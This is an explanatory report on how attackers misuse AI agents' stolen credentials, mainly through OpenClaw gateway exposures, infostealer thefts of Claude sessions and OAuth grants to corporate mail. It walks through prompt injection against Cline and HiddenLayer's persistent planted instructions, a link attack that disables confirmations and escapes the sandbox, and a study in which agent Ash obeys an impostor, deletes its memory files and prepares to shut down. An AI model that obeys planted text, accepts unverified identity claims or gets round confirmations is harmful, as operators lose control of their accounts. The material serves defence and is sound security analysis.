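# What attackers can do with an AI agent's stolen credentials

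## Agents, their operators and the credentials they hold

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions for someone through tools and accounts. Whereas a chatbot only returns text, an agent can read mail, check a calendar, send replies and run programs, often while the person is busy with something else. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and for whom it acts. Like any other program, the agent gets into the operator's accounts by presenting credentials, which are passwords, tokens and other digital keys that a service accepts as permission. The more an agent does, the more credentials it holds, and it usually keeps them on one machine. An attacker who steals them, or takes over the program that stores them, can get into the same accounts.

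Much of the early public evidence on such attacks concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the software engineer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the operator's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. It first became widely known as Clawdbot. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported that Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 at the request of Anthropic, whose chatbot has a similar name, Claude. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that he changed the name again a few days later.

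### One request, step by step

Suppose an operator has told her agent to deal with questions about her availability, and a colleague sends her a WhatsApp message asking whether she is free on Thursday afternoon. An agent like OpenClaw handles the message in five steps, and each step requires a credential.

1. **Reading the message.** The message arrives at the gateway, the agent's central program, which connects the model, the tools, the chat services and the operator's screen. In OpenClaw a single long-running gateway owns all the chat connections on a machine, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. It can receive the colleague's message because it has saved login data for the WhatsApp account. For Telegram or Discord it would hold a bot token, a key to an account that the service sets aside for a program.

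2. **Consulting the model.** The agent sends the message, along with its standing instructions and the earlier conversation, to a language model, which in most set-ups runs on another company's servers. With the text goes a model API key. This key lets a program use the model and charges the use to the key's owner.

3. **Calling a tool.** The model replies that the agent should look up Thursday in the calendar. The calendar is an integration, a connection that lets the agent use an outside service such as email, Slack or Salesforce. When the operator set it up, she logged in on the calendar company's own page and approved the connection there. That approval is an OAuth grant: a user's permission for an application to use an account, carried out with tokens instead of the password. The agent received two of them. It shows the access token, a short-lived key, each time it uses the calendar.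 When that key expires, it presents the refresh token, which lasts longer, and gets a new access token without troubling the operator. Some websites offer no such connection, and there the agent may work in a browser where the operator has already logged in. The browser then presents a session cookie, a file which proves that its holder has passed the login.

4. **Sending the reply.** The model drafts an answer and the gateway sends it over WhatsApp, using the same login data as in the first step. No further key is necessary: the login that lets the agent read the conversation also lets it write in it.

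5. **Reporting to the operator.** The operator opens an app or a web page, the control interface, to see what the agent has done. It connects to the gateway, normally with a token or password that belongs to the gateway itself. Everything the operator reads there has come through the gateway.

One question about Thursday has drawn on a chat login, a model API key, a pair of OAuth tokens and the gateway's own key. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, a page of the project's documentation, lists much more that a gateway keeps on disk, including Slack tokens, account details for model providers, and transcripts that can contain private messages, file contents and passwords pasted into a chat. The developers advise operators to assume that anything in the agent's data folder may be secret, and recommend strict file permissions and full-disk encryption. Disk encryption protects a stolen laptop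 that is switched off, but does little against malware on a running one. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, the project's own catalogue of dangers, still lists encrypting the stored tokens as work to be done. That would give only limited protection, since the gateway has to be able to decrypt a token to use it.

### Why a copied key works

Most of the keys in the example are bearer tokens, which are digital keys that work for whoever presents them. When the calendar service receives a request, it checks that it issued the token, that the token is still valid, and that the token covers the requested action. If all three checks pass, the service carries out the request. It cannot tell the operator's agent from a stranger's computer, because the token is the only proof of identity it receives. Session cookies and most API keys work the same way.

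A service can tie a token to a separate private key that never leaves the operator's machine and require fresh proof of that key with each request, so that a copied token is useless alone. It can also refuse requests from unfamiliar network addresses. Without such checks, an attacker can steal a token by copying it, and the operator loses nothing she would notice because her agent keeps working with the original.

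An operator who wants to connect a phone to OpenClaw's gateway creates a setup code. Until March 2026, that code contained the gateway's long-lived shared token or password, although a short-lived, single-purpose token would have been enough. Anyone who found the code in a chat history, a log or a screenshot could recover the long-lived token or password, according to OSV's *Pairing setup codes exposed long-lived shared gateway credentials* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

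### The Clawdbot exposure of January 2026

In late January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and founder of the security firm DVULN, did a cursory search for Clawdbot control interfaces that anyone on the internet could reach and found hundreds.

The control panels were exposed because the gateway treated connections from its own machine as the operator's and approved them automatically. Some operators had placed the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on, which made that traffic look local. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, called this a classic misconfiguration and added that many installations were properly secured.

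Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes between interfaces that the internet can reach, interfaces that an outsider can identify as Clawdbot, and interfaces that let an outsider in without a login. The hundreds that O'Reilly reported were reachable. He told the journalist Connor Jones that eight of those he examined by hand had no authentication at all and gave full access to the configuration and to running commands; *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) reproduces his remarks. The others he examined had varying levels of protection. He did not check every interface, so eight is the minimum number of gateways that were fully open.

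An open interface exposed nearly everything in the inventory above. O'Reilly warned, according to Krebs on Security (2026), that a visitor could read the agent's complete configuration file with every credential in it, including API keys, bot tokens, OAuth secrets and signing keys. The visitor could also retrieve months of private messages and attachments from every connected chat service.

The fullest account of what O'Reilly himself did comes from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) dates the case to 25 January and files it as AML.CS0048. By MITRE's account O'Reilly took three steps once he had found the interfaces:

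- He read credentials in the configuration file, which stored them as plain text. Across several installations he found keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram bot tokens, Slack OAuth credentials and the links that attach a new device to a Signal account.
- He typed requests into the interface's chat box, and the agent carried them out. At his request it printed the file that holds its standing instructions. He also invoked its skills, the add-on packages that teach the agent particular tasks.
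- By that route he obtained root access in the container. Root is the administrator account that may do anything, and a container is an enclosure that keeps a program apart from the rest of the computer. He therefore controlled everything inside the agent's enclosure, which is not yet the same as controlling the computer. On a few installations outsiders could reportedly run commands on the computer itself, Constantinescu wrote.

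The list of four harms comes from O'Reilly's remarks about what an attacker *could* do with the same access. The attacker could impersonate the operator, writing to the operator's contacts from accounts they already trust, and insert messages into ongoing conversations. The attacker could also take data out through the agent's existing integrations, so that the theft looks like normal traffic, and change what the operator sees by filtering out messages or altering the agent's responses before they appear.

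O'Reilly is not on record as having done any of the four to a real operator. MITRE writes in its step-by-step record that he "could have" used the tokens to copy private conversations and send messages in the user's name. A demonstration of these harms would add little, since anyone with a valid token that permits sending messages can send them. Changing what the operator sees on the gateway's screen takes more than a copied Slack token. The attacker has to control the gateway, or something else between the agent and the screen, and MITRE's summary of O'Reilly's actions doesn't mention him trying this.

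O'Reilly reported the flaw and the developers fixed it. He told 404 Media that Steinberger "immediately engaged", and he contributed fixes of his own. Older installations remained, and criminals looked for them. Pillar Security's *Caught in the wild real attack traffic targeting exposed Clawdbot gateways* describes a decoy gateway on which the company recorded strangers requesting chat histories, lists of paired devices and the state of the messaging connections. This is good evidence that attackers tried, but because a decoy has no operator to harm, it is not evidence that they succeeded. TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agents targeted by infostealer malware for the first time* reported that thieves have also taken OpenClaw configuration files using infostealers, malware that copies passwords, cookies and keys from an infected computer.

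O'Reilly told 404 Media that misconfigured logins and exposed administration pages are "as old as the web itself". One such page can now give an attacker more access than before. An agent is useful because it can read files, use credentials and run commands, so an operator cannot remove those powers altogether. O'Reilly advised giving an agent only the powers its job requires.

### Prompt injection and credential theft

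Much of the writing on agent security concerns a different attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the contents of, say, an incoming email as one run of text, and can't reliably tell which parts it should obey.

An attack on the AI coding assistant Cline provided an example within days of O'Reilly's warning. Cline's developers had set up an AI system to sort the problem reports that users file on the code-sharing site GitHub, and any GitHub user could trigger it by filing one. On 28 January an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get the package into an official Cline update, which put OpenClaw, with full system access,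 on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it. Krebs on Security reported the attack, drawing on an analysis by the security firm Grith.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use the agent's authority directly, without having to manipulate the agent through prompt injection. Prompt injection can fail because the model may ignore the planted text, and even when it succeeds, the operator's limits on the agent still apply. OpenClaw's developers warn that in a shared Slack workspace, anyone whose messages the agent accepts can induce it to use its tools, but only "within the agent's policy". With a copied token, the attacker can connect to Slack or the calendar service from their own computer. The request doesn't pass through the model, and the only remaining limits are those the service has attached to the token. Planted text and the actions that followed it will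 normally show up in the agent's transcript, whereas the use of a stolen token appears, if at all, in the records of the service that accepted it.

Someone who takes over the gateway has more power than either. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each gateway, and its *Trust model* treats anyone who can change the gateway's stored configuration as trusted. That person can rewrite the policy meant to restrain a persuader. With this access, O'Reilly typed instructions directly into the operator's input box and had no need to hide them in an email or a web page.

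Attackers can also begin by persuading an agent and end with lasting control of it. MITRE examined four OpenClaw cases from 25 January to 3 February 2026, all of them the work of researchers. In one, the security company HiddenLayer placed instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page ran a program, which added further instructions to the text the agent receives at the start of every later session, so the attacker could keep sending it orders remotely. In another, the victim only had to click a link. The malicious page connected to the gateway on the victim's computer and changed its configuration. An attacker could then turn off the requests for the user's confirmation, escape the agent's sandbox and run commands directly on the computer. The attack took milliseconds and did not require the attacker to persuade the model.

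## What each kind of stolen credential allows

O'Reilly listed four harms that an attacker could cause with full control of a Clawdbot gateway. Most thieves get less access. Someone who copies a single key from a laptop may be able to cause three of the four, or none, depending on what the key gives access to.

The table compares five kinds of access: a model API key, a token for one integration, a session cookie for an account with an AI service such as Claude or ChatGPT, control of the gateway, and a position between the agent and the model. An attacker between the agent and the model runs, or has broken into, a service that relays the agent's requests. This position leads to some of the same harms as a stolen key, though it isn't one. "Insert messages" means adding text to an ongoing conversation, either with the operator's contacts or between the operator, the agent and the model.

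| What the attacker has | Pose as the operator | Insert messages | Take data out | Change what the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Token for one integration | In that service, if the token acts for the operator's own account and allows writing | In that service, if the token allows writing | Whatever the token can read there | Not on the agent's screen |
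| Session cookie for an AI account | Only through connected accounts | In the account's own chats, and through connected accounts | Saved chats, and connected accounts | Partly |
| Control of the gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the agent's screen |
| Position between agent and model | Only by steering the agent | Yes | Whatever the agent sends to the model, and more by steering the agent | Only the model's answers |

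### Reading the table

An agent presents its model API key only to the model provider, and the key gives access only to what the provider holds, which doesn't include the operator's mail and chat logins. A thief who uses the key starts a new conversation with the model that contains none of the operator's material. Okta, which sells login and identity software, says that such keys are easy to sell because a buyer can run a model on someone else's account. The entry in the data column is "rarely" because some providers also store files for the programs that use their models, and a key may cover that storage. A thief can also use up the operator's spending limit, which stops the agent from answering. The operator will notice that the agent has stopped, but the thief still can't control what appears on her screen.

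A token for one integration allows much more, but only inside that service. A thief with a Slack token that has the right permissions can read the operator's channels, post under her name and reply in threads. None of this affects the program that draws the agent's screen, but the thief can still mislead the agent indirectly. If he deletes a message from a channel, an agent that later summarises the channel will leave that message out.

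A token permits only the actions listed in its scopes. Google, for example, has separate scopes for reading and sending Gmail messages, so a thief with a read-only token can copy the mailbox but can't send email.

A forged message carries the name of the account that the stolen token belongs to. Anthropic advises companies that put Claude in shared work channels to create a dedicated account for it in each service, and not to connect an employee's own login. A thief who copied the token for such an account would write as the agent and see only the folders and calendars that the company had shared with it. Anthropic points out that the agent's activity also appears under a separate identity in Google's audit log, which makes misuse easier to spot. By contrast, a key with Google's domain-wide delegation can act for any user in the company unless an administrator has limited the delegation.

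A session cookie for an AI account lets a thief open the operator's chat window, read her saved conversations and type into them. He can also write to her colleagues if she has connected her mail or Slack to the account. The last column is marked "partly" because he can delete chats, add to them or change the standing instructions that the account applies to later ones, and she may then read the results. He can't rewrite a new answer on its way to her, since it goes straight from the AI company's servers to her browser.

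Whoever controls the gateway can do all four, because it holds the agent's keys and supplies what the operator sees on her screen. A thief who has only copied the gateway's own token or password must also be able to reach the gateway over a network, which is why the exposed Clawdbot interfaces mattered so much. Full control of the gateway doesn't give an attacker control of the operator's other devices. If she opens Slack on her phone, she sees the messages stored in Slack, including any the gateway hid from her.

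The connection between an agent and its model is normally encrypted, so a stranger on the same wireless network can't read it, but a router can. Routers are services that pass requests and answers between an agent and one or more model providers. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a new one to the provider. An attacker who controls the router can therefore read everything the agent sends to the model, such as an email it has to summarise, and can rewrite the model's answer. If the attacker adds an instruction to post a message, the agent may post it with its own valid Slack token, which the attacker never needs to see.

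This is weaker than control of the gateway. The agent's rules still apply, so if they require the operator's confirmation, the operator can stop the message. The router also handles only the traffic to the model. It can falsify the agent's summary of an incoming WhatsApp message, but it can't hide the message itself if the gateway shows it to the operator.

### What one batch of stolen data contained

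A thief often gets several of these keys at once, because an infostealer copies whatever it finds on a computer. In September 2026 Okta published a study of data that such malware had collected. The data came from a batch that appeared on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026, where it was free because sellers of stolen data give some of it away to attract subscribers. The batch held seven gigabytes in 5,871 folders, each from one infected machine, and the machines were in 162 countries.

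The researchers searched the folders for the cookies that keep users logged in to companies offering AI services, then counted how many had not reached their expiry date by 2 August.

| Provider | Machines | Different tokens found | Unexpired on 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 |
| Amazon | 245 | 349 | 254 |
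| Gamma | 154 | 160 | 131 |
| Notion | 86 | 90 | 79 |
| Character.ai | 34 | 38 | 31 |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 16 |
| Poe | 26 | 28 | 25 |
| Pika AI | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The first two rows are a poor measure of AI use because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for all their services. A person who has only ever used Gmail counts towards Google's total. Okta's conclusion that AI-related session tokens turned up on most of the infected machines is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. Anthropic's row is a better guide to accounts opened to use AI. Its tokens were on 404 machines, or about 7% of the total. Fewer than a third of Anthropic's tokens were unexpired, compared with 94% of Google's. The gap may reflect how long each company lets a login last.

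OpenAI is missing from the table because it issues its login tokens in another format, which the researchers counted separately. They found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 555 unencrypted ones that probably belonged to AI services. Across both groups, 1,843 tokens had not expired. Encryption doesn't protect the account holder, because a thief who can't read a token's contents can still send it to the service, which will decrypt it.

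Many of the unencrypted tokens last only minutes or an hour, but malware on the computer can also take the refresh token that the browser uses to get new ones.

The researchers also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines. Most people with an infected home computer have probably never created such a key, but anyone who runs an agent like OpenClaw is likely to have at least one, often in a plain-text configuration file. Some newer infostealers search for keys in the Anthropic and OpenAI formats and for the places where AI tools keep their settings.

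These figures come from one free batch, and nobody knows how it compares with the data that criminals pay for. The owners of the machines are not a representative sample of AI users either; one had caught the malware from a doctored copy of a computer game. The larger weakness is that the researchers counted the session tokens without testing them, which would have meant illegally logging in to strangers' accounts. An unexpired token may still fail because the service ended the session early, the user's employer spotted the leak and reset the account, or the service accepts logins only from certain network addresses. Okta acknowledges these obstacles but concludes that many of the tokens are "still valid", which an expiry date alone can't show. The company also sells a product that detects stolen sessions.

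The study is better evidence of a market for stolen AI sessions. It found software that picks out sessions for AI services from stolen logs, and a vendor who specialised in selling those sessions.

### The Claude session thefts of August 2026

Within weeks there was evidence that attackers could use stolen AI sessions. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 Anthropic emailed a number of Claude users that someone had taken over their login sessions. The emails named six infostealers: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. All are general-purpose malware that usually arrives with an unofficial download. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game.

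According to the notice, which Paganini (2026) quotes at length in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*, the malware copied Claude sessions along with saved passwords and much else, without targeting Claude specifically, and may have been on some computers for a long time. In August, someone began picking the Claude sessions out of the stolen data and using them.

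Two-factor login did not stop this. It requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone, but only at login. After that, the site checks only the session cookie, so a thief who loads a copy into his own browser is already logged in and doesn't need a code. Some services also check for other signs of theft, such as a session that moves from one country to another within minutes. Okta notes that criminals have tools to evade this check by making their traffic appear to come from elsewhere.

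The thieves used the accounts to run Claude at the owners' expense. Anthropic told users this was the likely cause if their usage limits had seemed to refill and then drain while they were away. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) explains that a thief could also spend any extra credits the owner had bought, and trigger further purchases if automatic top-ups were on. Earlier in the year, scammers used leaked passwords or stolen sessions to get into Claude accounts and abuse saved payment details and gift subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning*.

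Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. Signing a user out makes the service reject the old cookie, including the stolen copy, but it doesn't remove the malware. The notice warned that if the infostealer was still on the computer, "your next login session could be stolen the same way", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* (2026). The company told users to clean the computer before changing their passwords for this reason.

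The observed harm was the theft of paid usage, which is not one of O'Reilly's four harms. The same cookie would also have let the thieves read every saved chat. Users noticed the theft because it used their allowance. Reading old chats uses none of the allowance, so it would not have alerted them in the same way.

### What a connected mailbox adds

Many people have connected their Claude account to their email. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can then search and read Gmail messages, draft and send new ones, and reply to or forward existing ones. It can see that an email has an attachment but can't open the attachment. In Google Drive it can read, share and move files or put them in the bin, and in Google Calendar it can create and delete events.

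In December 2025, Anthropic's guide *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar integrations* said that the Gmail connection could not create or modify emails. A thief with a stolen session could therefore have used it to read the victim's mail but not to write any. By late 2026, a stolen session cookie could also let a thief send mail in the victim's name.

When the user connected her Gmail account, Google issued an OAuth grant to Anthropic, whose servers hold the resulting tokens. The cookie contains no Gmail credentials, but the thief doesn't need them. He asks Claude to find the message he wants, and Claude fetches it with the user's permissions.

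By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends an email or shares a file. This helps protect against planted instructions, because the real user sees the request and can refuse it. But a thief using the session sees the request instead and can approve it. Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans for organisations offer a firmer limit. According to Anthropic, owners can block an action for everyone, for instance by letting Claude read mail but not send it, and individual users cannot override the setting.

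A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, could give an attacker the same powers without a stolen credential. The extension could not reliably distinguish the user's requests from those of a malicious script, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026). Another extension in the same browser could therefore pose as the user and have Claude read her Gmail, fetch her Drive files or send an email. This describes possible attacks rather than actual thefts.

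On 2 September 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some of the accounts hijacked in the August thefts "held standing access into corporate Gmail and Drive". Its summary is reprinted on a Dominican news site as Despertar Matinal's *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (2026). The claim is quite likely true, given how common such connections are. But it doesn't show that the attackers used that access, and the misuse Anthropic described to its customers was that attackers drained their allowances.

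### Work mail in a personal AI account

VentureBeat's headline went further and called the connections to corporate Gmail "grants no IT admin can revoke". The underlying worry is real. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a person with separate Claude accounts for work and private use who connects her work Gmail to the private one. If an infostealer then infects her home computer, an attacker can use the stolen cookie for her private Claude account to reach her employer's mail. The employer didn't create that account and can't sign her out of it.

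On revoking the grant, though, the headline is wrong. Employers manage Gmail and Drive through Google Workspace, the business version of Google's services, and Google's documentation gives their administrators several ways to see such grants and end them:

- A list of accessed apps shows every outside application that has used the company's Google data, how many users it has, and which scopes it asks for.
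- An administrator can mark any application as blocked, for the whole company or for one department, after which it can't reach any Google data.
- An administrator can restrict a whole service such as Gmail. Applications that the company has not marked as trusted then stop working, and Google revokes their tokens.

The administrator can also open a single employee's page and remove an application there. This was possible well before the August thefts. In June, Кравченко (2025) asked other administrators for a faster method in *Hello ) Might you help me with GAM command please*, because removing one application from 400 accounts by hand would take several hours. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* warns that an employee can approve a removed application again unless the administrator also blocks it.

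The administrator's main difficulty is knowing which grants to end. By default, Google lets employees connect any outside application without asking, and a new one typically takes a day or two to appear in the administrator's list. The list shows the application's name, number of users and scopes, but not whether the connected Claude account belongs to the company or the employee. An information-security administrator, 김지호_정보보호사무국, raised a similar problem in 2026 on a forum of the software company Atlassian. Personal and company Claude accounts use the same web address, so filtering by address can't separate them. If a company uses Claude itself, blocking the application may also cut off its legitimate users.

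Anthropic offers a more precise control, but only to customers on its Enterprise plan. Once a company has proved that it owns its email domain, it can stop outside Claude accounts from connecting to accounts under that domain on Gmail, Slack and about twenty other services. Anthropic says the setting applies only to new connections, so a work mailbox that an employee connected last year stays connected. It also says that administrators receive no notice of blocked attempts, and that Claude allows the connection if a service doesn't identify the account holder.

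Enterprise customers can also take over personal Claude accounts registered under a company address, as Anthropic's *Claim and migrate accounts on your domain* explains. This doesn't cover accounts registered under a private address.

Ending the grant also doesn't delete data Claude has already fetched. Anthropic keeps that data with the chat where the user requested it until the user deletes the chat. If Claude summarised a contract from a user's work mail in March, a thief with her session can read the summary in August, even if her employer blocked the connection in June. Only the account's owner or Anthropic can block access to that copy, by deleting the chat or ending the session.

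ChatGPT users can connect Google accounts as well, and OpenAI likewise says that access follows the user's Google permissions and the workspace's settings.

Google has since tightened control over how agents access its services. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), published on 24 November, announced official connection points for agents, with built-in user confirmations, audit logs and more controls for administrators. From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require agents to use them, as Smith explains in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (2026). The generally available Gmail connection can search, read and draft emails, but it can't send, reply to or forward them. Business customers and developers have complained that the new controls could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens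 Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

The change may do little against the thefts described here. Google allows only approved partners to send, but Smith points out that Claude's connector still lists sending as a feature, so someone who stole a Claude session could still send. Someone who copies a token from a smaller developer's agent may not lose much either, because Google's older interface will still respond to agents' requests, though more slowly. Using it this way breaches Google's terms, but that is unlikely to deter a thief.

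## Impersonating the operator

An attacker can impersonate the operator to people who know her, to services that accept her tokens, or to her own agent. Each relies on different evidence of identity, so an attacker can succeed with one and fail with another.

| Audience | Evidence it relies on | What a thief may hold | What he may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know the operator | The sending account, the earlier conversation, her tone, knowledge of shared business | A token or login that can write from her account, and her message history | Her voice and face, and anything she agreed in person |
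| Services | A valid token, sometimes together with a known device or network address | The token | The device or the address |
| Her agent | The sender's account, the gateway's own token or a device key, the way a request sounds | Whichever of these he copied | Logins she keeps on another device |

### People who know the operator

People seldom ask for proof when a message comes from a colleague's usual account, so a thief who can write from the operator's account has usually passed the main check already. A recipient who still has doubts will consider whether the message sounds like the operator and whether the request makes sense. The thief can use her old messages to imitate her style and make a plausible request.

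Suppose the operator runs a small firm and has promised to pay a supplier on Friday. From her messages, a thief can learn that she writes to her bookkeeper in short lines without a greeting, that the bookkeeper pays bills on her word alone, and that this bill is still open. On Thursday, the thief could write from her usual account, in her usual tone, and ask the bookkeeper to send the expected payment to a different bank account. Without the message history, the thief would have to guess at these details. Imitating her style doesn't take much skill, since the thief can give the old messages to a language model and ask for a similar draft.

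An agent's records can give a thief unusually complete material for impersonating the operator. With a stolen Slack token, the thief can read how she writes at work, and the gateway may also hold her WhatsApp messages to her family. The agent may already have summarised this material. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, examined a theft from an OpenClaw user and found that the malware had taken the agent's memory files, which the company called "a blueprint of the user's life". The files probably contained daily logs of the user's activities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life*.

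The history leaves out whatever the operator settled by phone or in person. A bookkeeper who calls her to check will uncover the fraud at once, and she may notice his reply in her inbox unless the thief hides it. This kind of fraud through a stolen agent is also still a prediction. Transformer's *Moltbook isn't an AI zoo. It's an unsecured AI biolab* says it is "not hard to imagine" an attacker taking over someone's OpenClaw and using it to phish all their contacts, but gives no example.

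### What a service sees

A service checks whether the token is valid, not the tone of the request. Only on some services does the token show that an agent is involved, which matters a great deal when someone later has to reconstruct a theft.

The terms for this difference come from *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for token exchange, in which a program gives a token to the server that issues tokens and gets back another for use with a different service. The standard distinguishes two arrangements for a program that acts for a user. Under impersonation, the new token names only the user. The program has her rights within the limits of that token, and the service can't tell the two apart. "Impersonation" doesn't imply a crime here, since the user may well have authorised the program. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token names the user as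 its subject ("sub") and the program as the actor ("act").

Suppose a mail service records an email to a supplier at 14:02. The identity fields below use invented names and follow the sample tokens in the standard's appendix.

| Field | Entry under impersonation | Entry under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 | 14:02 |
| Action | Sent an email to a supplier | Sent an email to a supplier |
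| Subject (sub) | operator@example.com | operator@example.com |
| Actor (act) | None | agent@example.com |

The operator now says she never sent this email. The impersonation entry shows only that someone presented a valid token carrying her rights. An investigator cannot tell from the entry whether it was the operator herself, her agent, or a thief.

The delegation entry shows that the request used a token issued for the agent. This means the operator did not send the email from her own mail program, though she may have told the agent to send it. The investigator also knows which application's access to cut off first. But a thief who has copied the agent's token leaves exactly the same entry, so the investigator can't tell from it whether the agent or a thief sent the email.

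A token can also name the application that requested it, in an optional field. Even an impersonation token may therefore reveal that an agent's software was involved, if the service records that field. If one program passes the work to another, the token can list the whole chain of actors, with the current one outermost. Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the user and the current actor. The earlier actors are listed only for information, but they would still help an investigator find out which program started the chain.

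Few of these fields are compulsory, and the server that issues a token decides whether to name an actor. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's proposal for another standard, McGuinness (2026) says that existing standards provide the components for representing an agent acting for a person, but no consistent way to do so across different kinds of token. An investigator who follows an agent's actions through several companies' logs may therefore find the agent named in only some of them.

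Jones and colleagues warn that token exchange also lets anyone with a stolen token trade it for tokens to other services if the issuing server doesn't check which program is asking.

### The agent and its owner

The agent also has to recognise its operator, because it takes orders from her. Sometimes the gateway's software checks who is speaking, and sometimes the language model has to infer it.

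*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) tested the model's judgement. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and it could edit its own instructions. One agent, Ash, belonged to a man called Chris.

A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, was still the researcher's, and refused again.

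The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its earlier suspicions, and it accepted the researcher as Chris based on the name and tone. When told to, it began preparing to shut down its system. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of dealings with people. Finally, the researcher changed Ash's name and gave it new instructions about who had administrative control.

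Discord user IDs are the same in a private channel as in a shared one, so the impostor's ID still differed from Chris's. But Ash seems to have had no permanent record of which ID belonged to Chris. It didn't need one in the first channel, where it had seen the same account change its name. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed ID into the agent's standing instructions. They add that this gets harder when an agent works across several platforms, some of which may not offer a stable identifier.

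The result comes from one agent in one episode, so it shows that the deception can work but not how often. The agents also had few restrictions on their tools. The reassignment of control was probably less complete than it sounds, since it consisted of new instructions to the agent. Chris presumably kept control of the machine Ash ran on, in which case he could have restored the agent from outside.

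Still, an agent that accepts an impostor as its owner may give the impostor's orders great weight. In another episode of the study, a researcher pressed Ash into promising to leave the Discord server, and Ash stood by the promise for over an hour. When Chris told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should stay, Ash complied immediately.

#### What stolen credentials would change

The researcher used only a false name, not stolen credentials. If the researcher had logged in to Discord as Chris, the messages would have carried Chris's fixed ID and passed the check that worked in the shared channel. Writing the ID into the instructions would not have stopped the impostor either. This is an inference, since the study did not test it, but it follows from how the check works.

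Whether a thief can impersonate the operator depends on which login he has. With the Discord bot token of the agent, Ash, he could write to other people as Ash, but he could not give Ash orders as its operator, Chris. For that he would need Chris's personal login, which an infostealer might find on the same computer. On WhatsApp, an agent may use the operator's own account, in which case the agent's saved login would be enough to write as the operator.

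Like Ash, several of OpenClaw's own software checks relied on names that people can change. The gateway can keep a list of people whose messages the agent will accept. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), before version 2026.5.7 the list for Discord could match people by display name, so anyone who adopted a listed name could gain access to the agent. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* describes the same flaw in the Slack connection. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces 13 security advisories to this weakness and recommends lists that contain only fixed IDs. An attacker who has stolen a listed account would still get past such a list.

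A thief with the gateway's own keys may not need a chat account, because the gateway, according to the Slack advisory, still trusts anyone who has logged in as its operator. In the theft that Hudson Rock examined, the malware took the gateway token and the private key that the victim's device uses to sign messages. Hudson Rock warns that an attacker could use that key to sign messages as the victim's device and perhaps pass the checks meant to keep out unknown devices. Tying access to a private key helps only if malware can't copy the key, and in this case the key was stored in an ordinary file.

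#### Asking the impostor questions

An agent that doubts a visitor's identity could ask questions to check it, as a bank does by phone. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examined how five language models handle this. A user claimed to be one of the model's developers, and every model answered that it couldn't confirm the claim. The user then asked the model for a test that would tell a real developer from an ordinary user.

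Claude refused to write questions because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but said that good answers would show knowledge and not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote the questions, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The answers combined published information about the models with general engineering knowledge, and nobody had supplied a credential.

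An operator's stolen history would prepare a thief better for such a test. The thief could look up the answer to a question such as what she had arranged with her accountant last week. This again goes further than the experiment, which concerned developers, not operators, and in which the false identity gave no additional access. Qwen and Mistral replied that the user had gained no new permissions, and Llama still refused requests for API keys and other secrets. Abbas and Xu conclude that proof of identity has to come from a separate security component, and that nothing a model decides in conversation should change a user's permissions.

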